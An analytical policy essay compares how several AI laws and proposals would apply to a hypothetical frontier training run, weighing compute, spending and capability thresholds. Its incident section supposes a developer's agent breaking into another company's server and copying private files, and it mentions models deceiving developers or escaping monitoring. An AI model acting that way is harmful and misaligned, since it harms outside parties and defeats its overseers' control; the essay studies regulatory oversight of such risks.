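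SB 53 requires nothing for this run, because it uses less than half of the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer could add 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP of later training before the law applied.

Anthropic's proposal would apply from the start, since its threshold is also 10^25 FLOP and the developer meets both the revenue and spending tests. The developer would have to secure the training machines and publish a safety framework that names the model. It would also have to certify each year that it had followed the framework, with civil penalties for a materially false certificate.

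Executive Order 14409 lets the developer ask whether an unfinished model is covered, but officials can't measure the model's hacking ability until a checkpoint is good enough to test, probably in March. The embedded evaluators could start in November by reading the plan for the run, then examine the reinforcement learning tasks in March.

### Four months of internal use

None of these rules requires anyone's permission before the developer's staff start using the model in April. The Commission would say that the systemic risk duties continue throughout, and this developer would struggle to disagree because it plans to sell the model in August. SB 53 still imposes no duty, and the federal testing period hasn't begun.

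Under Anthropic's proposal, the next six-monthly risk report would cover the model if it were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. Four months of internal use would have a two-in-three chance of including a report's due date. Otherwise, outsiders might read nothing about the model until its release. The embedded evaluators would publish at least every three months, so at least one of their reports would appear during internal use. Anthropic also wants such evaluators to monitor how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, which could change quickly once staff have a better model.

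Suppose in June one of the developer's agents breaks into another company's server and copies private files, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. SB 53 doesn't apply to the model, and wouldn't require a report if it did. California took that position on the real break-in at Hugging Face, according to Pho. Anthropic's proposal wouldn't require a report either, unless the agent had also taken the model's weights or deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The White House told developers in October 2026 to disclose incidents immediately, but specified no penalty. The embedded evaluators could see the incident log and publish what they found.

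### The chatbot and the hiring tool

Before 1 August the developer must send the AI Office its model report and, unless one of the Code's two exceptions applies, give outside evaluators access to the model. If the NSA decides that the model is covered and trusted partners are due to receive it on 15 July, the developer may, but does not have to, give the government access from 15 June, while its own staff are still using the model.

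Anthropic's proposal would require a system card on release if the model were materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or had weaker safeguards than a comparable model. If the outside evaluator had too little time, an agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models. EU law sets a simpler requirement for the chatbot itself, which is that people must be told they are talking to an AI.

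The rules on hiring take effect last, about 13 months after the chip order. The developer has to pass on its technical documentation, and the recruitment company must finish its conformity assessment before the December launch. Employers' duties begin when they start using the tool. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the recruitment company about the June break-in.

American states have found product rules for hiring hard to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.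 A narrower definition would fix that example, but a hiring law would still have to cover thousands of employers, most of whom know very little about how the AI works.

### Three times the compute

A run three times as large takes 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP and can follow the same calendar if it uses 60,000 chips instead of 20,000. The EU duties, the duties in Anthropic's proposal, the work of the embedded evaluators and the rules for the hiring tool all stay the same. Whether the executive order applies depends on a model's hacking ability, so it could cover either model, both or neither.

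Only the state laws treat the two runs differently. SB 53 applies from 1 January, when the developer starts a run meant to exceed 10^26 FLOP, although the total doesn't pass that figure until 18 February. The developer must have a safety framework at once, send California summaries of any risk assessments during the months of internal use, and publish a transparency report on 1 August. New York requires a disclosure statement before development starts, and Illinois requires an audit every year.

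The legal difference is large even though the technical difference is fairly modest. By the 2020 scaling law, tripling the compute lowers pre-training loss by about 6 percent.

| Rules | Trigger | First duty in the example | Inspector | Inspector's or authority's power | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | More than 10^25 FLOP (both runs) | Notice to the Commission in November, before training | AI Office; outside evaluators before release | AI Office can demand access; Commission can order changes, restrict or recall | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
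| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP (larger run only); most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Safety framework on 1 January, when training starts | None; a state office receives reports | Attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, at a level the NSA sets (possibly either run) | None; voluntary access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Federal testers | Test and advise | None |
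| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (both runs) | Security before and during training | Independent evaluator | Evaluator can publish criticism; an agency or court could block later models | Fines that rise with revenue and repeated violations |
| Embedded evaluation | The company's consent (both runs) | Access from the planning stage | Evaluators on site | Publish findings and go to the board | None |
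| EU product rules | Use in hiring (both runs) | Self-assessment before the December launch | The recruitment company; later a national authority | Authority can order correction or withdrawal | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Three of the six sets of rules depend on the number of operations used in training. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why this measure is attractive. Models that take more compute to train are generally more capable than others of the same type. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers because they can't afford such large runs.

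Another advantage is that a regulator can learn about the run before it starts. In November the developer can't say whether its model will be able to break into a bank, but it knows within a small margin how many operations the run will take.

Large runs are also hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the smaller run needs 28 megawatts for 52 days.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of SB 1047 defended its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. The figure wasn't based on research showing that models become dangerous at that level. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models also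 do better with more computing power at the time of use, which a training threshold doesn't count. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, and the threshold applies to each one separately.

Counting will get harder too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a successor model trained below the threshold should be covered if its developer used a better training method discovered by a model above the threshold. They ask the same about models that keep learning after release, whose "training" might never end. If states answered differently, one model could be covered in New York and exempt in California, even though both laws set the threshold at 10^26.

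### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

The best evidence against the state threshold is Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, fell below it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to the passage backslashN quotes.

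SB 53 could still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a commenter replying to backslashN points out that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having exceeded it. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold, so a covered company may not have to publish them for several of its best models.

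Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly training becomes more efficient. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models, so the researchers combined many of them into a single scale for comparing models from different years. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs one sixth of the compute after a year to reach the same ability, and after two years

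1 / (6 × 6) = 1/36.

A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026 would therefore take about 2.8 × 10^24 in December 2028. By then it would be below both California's threshold and the EU's, having dropped below the EU's after about 15 months. A developer that stayed just under 10^26 FLOP in 2028 could build a model as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10^27 in 2026. David Sacks puts today's leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On these figures, SB 53 would exempt a 2028 model more capable than any on sale now.

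The sixfold rate is an estimate and may not continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about threefold a year, which is also fast for a legislature to keep up with. At that rate, the drift over two years would be a factor of 9, and a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fall below the EU's threshold after 25 months.

Algorithmic progress could also quickly weaken a treaty that limits training compute. The 16 chips that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave unmonitored need about five years to reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP. After two years of sixfold progress a year, they could train an equally capable model in about 50 days. The draft's ban on AI research is meant to prevent that progress, so the treaty depends heavily on the ban, which is its least enforceable part.

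Regulators could lower the threshold every year. The AI Act mentions algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to amend the threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. But a lower threshold covers more companies, because smaller runs cost less. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $4 million.

Sacks makes this objection to a draft bill he attributes to Anthropic. He warns that its 10^25 threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He is right that many startups could afford such a run. Anthropic's June proposal avoids the problem by exempting companies below both its revenue and its spending thresholds. Raising the threshold to 10^27, where Sacks puts the frontier, would be worse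 because it would exempt the Claude models that set records with less than 10^26.

### Testing for dangerous abilities instead

A law could apply to any model that can do something dangerous, however its developer trained it. Testers can, for example, have novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The Frontier Model Forum describes such trials, and some developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

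King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill that would require developers to give federal testers access to models with certain capabilities. It would also cover systems that combine several models, so a developer couldn't avoid this requirement by using many small ones. Developers wouldn't need approval to release a model, and the NSA director could only offer guidance on the problems found.

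The main weakness of a capability trigger is timing. In the example, nobody could run a useful capability test before March, so a law with this trigger couldn't require notice in November or security for the training machines in January. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. Compulsory testing would reduce that incentive, but the law would then need another trigger to determine who had to test.

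Test results can also be too imprecise to decide whether a law applies. If 4 of 20 novices succeed alone and 7 of 20 others succeed with the model, the model seems to raise the success rate from 20 to 35 percent. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +42 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. Testers would need around 140 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

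The EU partly avoids fixed test scores by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. This keeps the definition current, but a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it is no longer among the most advanced.

Pre-training loss is easier to measure precisely, and developers can track it during a run. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan doubts that loss alone is enough to set such limits. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them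 are rough, but the three Claude models came from the same company.

A limit on loss might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and the share of AI development that AI performs. This combination seems to measure danger better than loss does, but it would be much harder to write into law as a single threshold.

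### Counting research spending

Spending is easier to measure than ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer in the example would qualify before it ordered its chips, and both of its runs would be covered. A startup would be exempt, and so would a large company whose AI only processed insurance claims.

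A better algorithm wouldn't move a company below this threshold unless the company also cut its spending. Leading developers tend to spend what they save on larger runs or more experiments. Lawmakers would therefore have to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold.

An efficient lab could still stay below the threshold. The smaller run costs at least $64 million in computing at $2 per chip-hour, so a lab could repeat it 15 times in a year for under $1 billion, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Companies could also dispute which engineers and chips count toward general-purpose research. Accountants can settle such disputes more easily than testers can determine what a model can do, but they would need access to internal records.

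### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use spending to trigger regulation of a company's activities as a whole, which they call entity-based regulation. They compare it with banking regulation. Regulators approve each drug because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

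Several dangers in AI have little to do with any one model's size. A foreign government could steal a training method instead of a model. An employee could sabotage the system that monitors agents. A company might also combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model trained on dangerous biological data, and create a risk that neither posed alone. An inspector who could examine only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might miss all of these. In the example, entity-based rules would cover the four months of internal use and the June break-in if lawmakers wrote duties for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what those duties should be.

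SB 53 already takes this approach in part, because it uses a model's compute to identify the developer and then puts duties on the company. The executive branch is considering a proposal closer to the full approach, which Lawfare describes as a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. A company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Lawmakers would still have to choose a trigger, because the organisation would need a definition of a frontier developer.

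Entity-based rules don't tell an evaluator which models to test. A large developer may have dozens, most of them harmless, and testing them all would waste scarce staff time. The evaluator could use compute and early capability results to help choose, and can correct a poor choice much sooner than a legislature can. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses are still useful.

A small company that catches up cheaply is a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of sixfold a year, that cuts the cost of a given ability by a factor of about 61 in two years. The $64 million run would then cost about $1 million, and no plausible spending threshold would cover the company that paid for it. Under rules for large developers, governments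 can learn of a dangerous ability when it first appears, but they then have perhaps two years before many others can afford it. Anthropic therefore proposes public spending on disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which it says take years to build.
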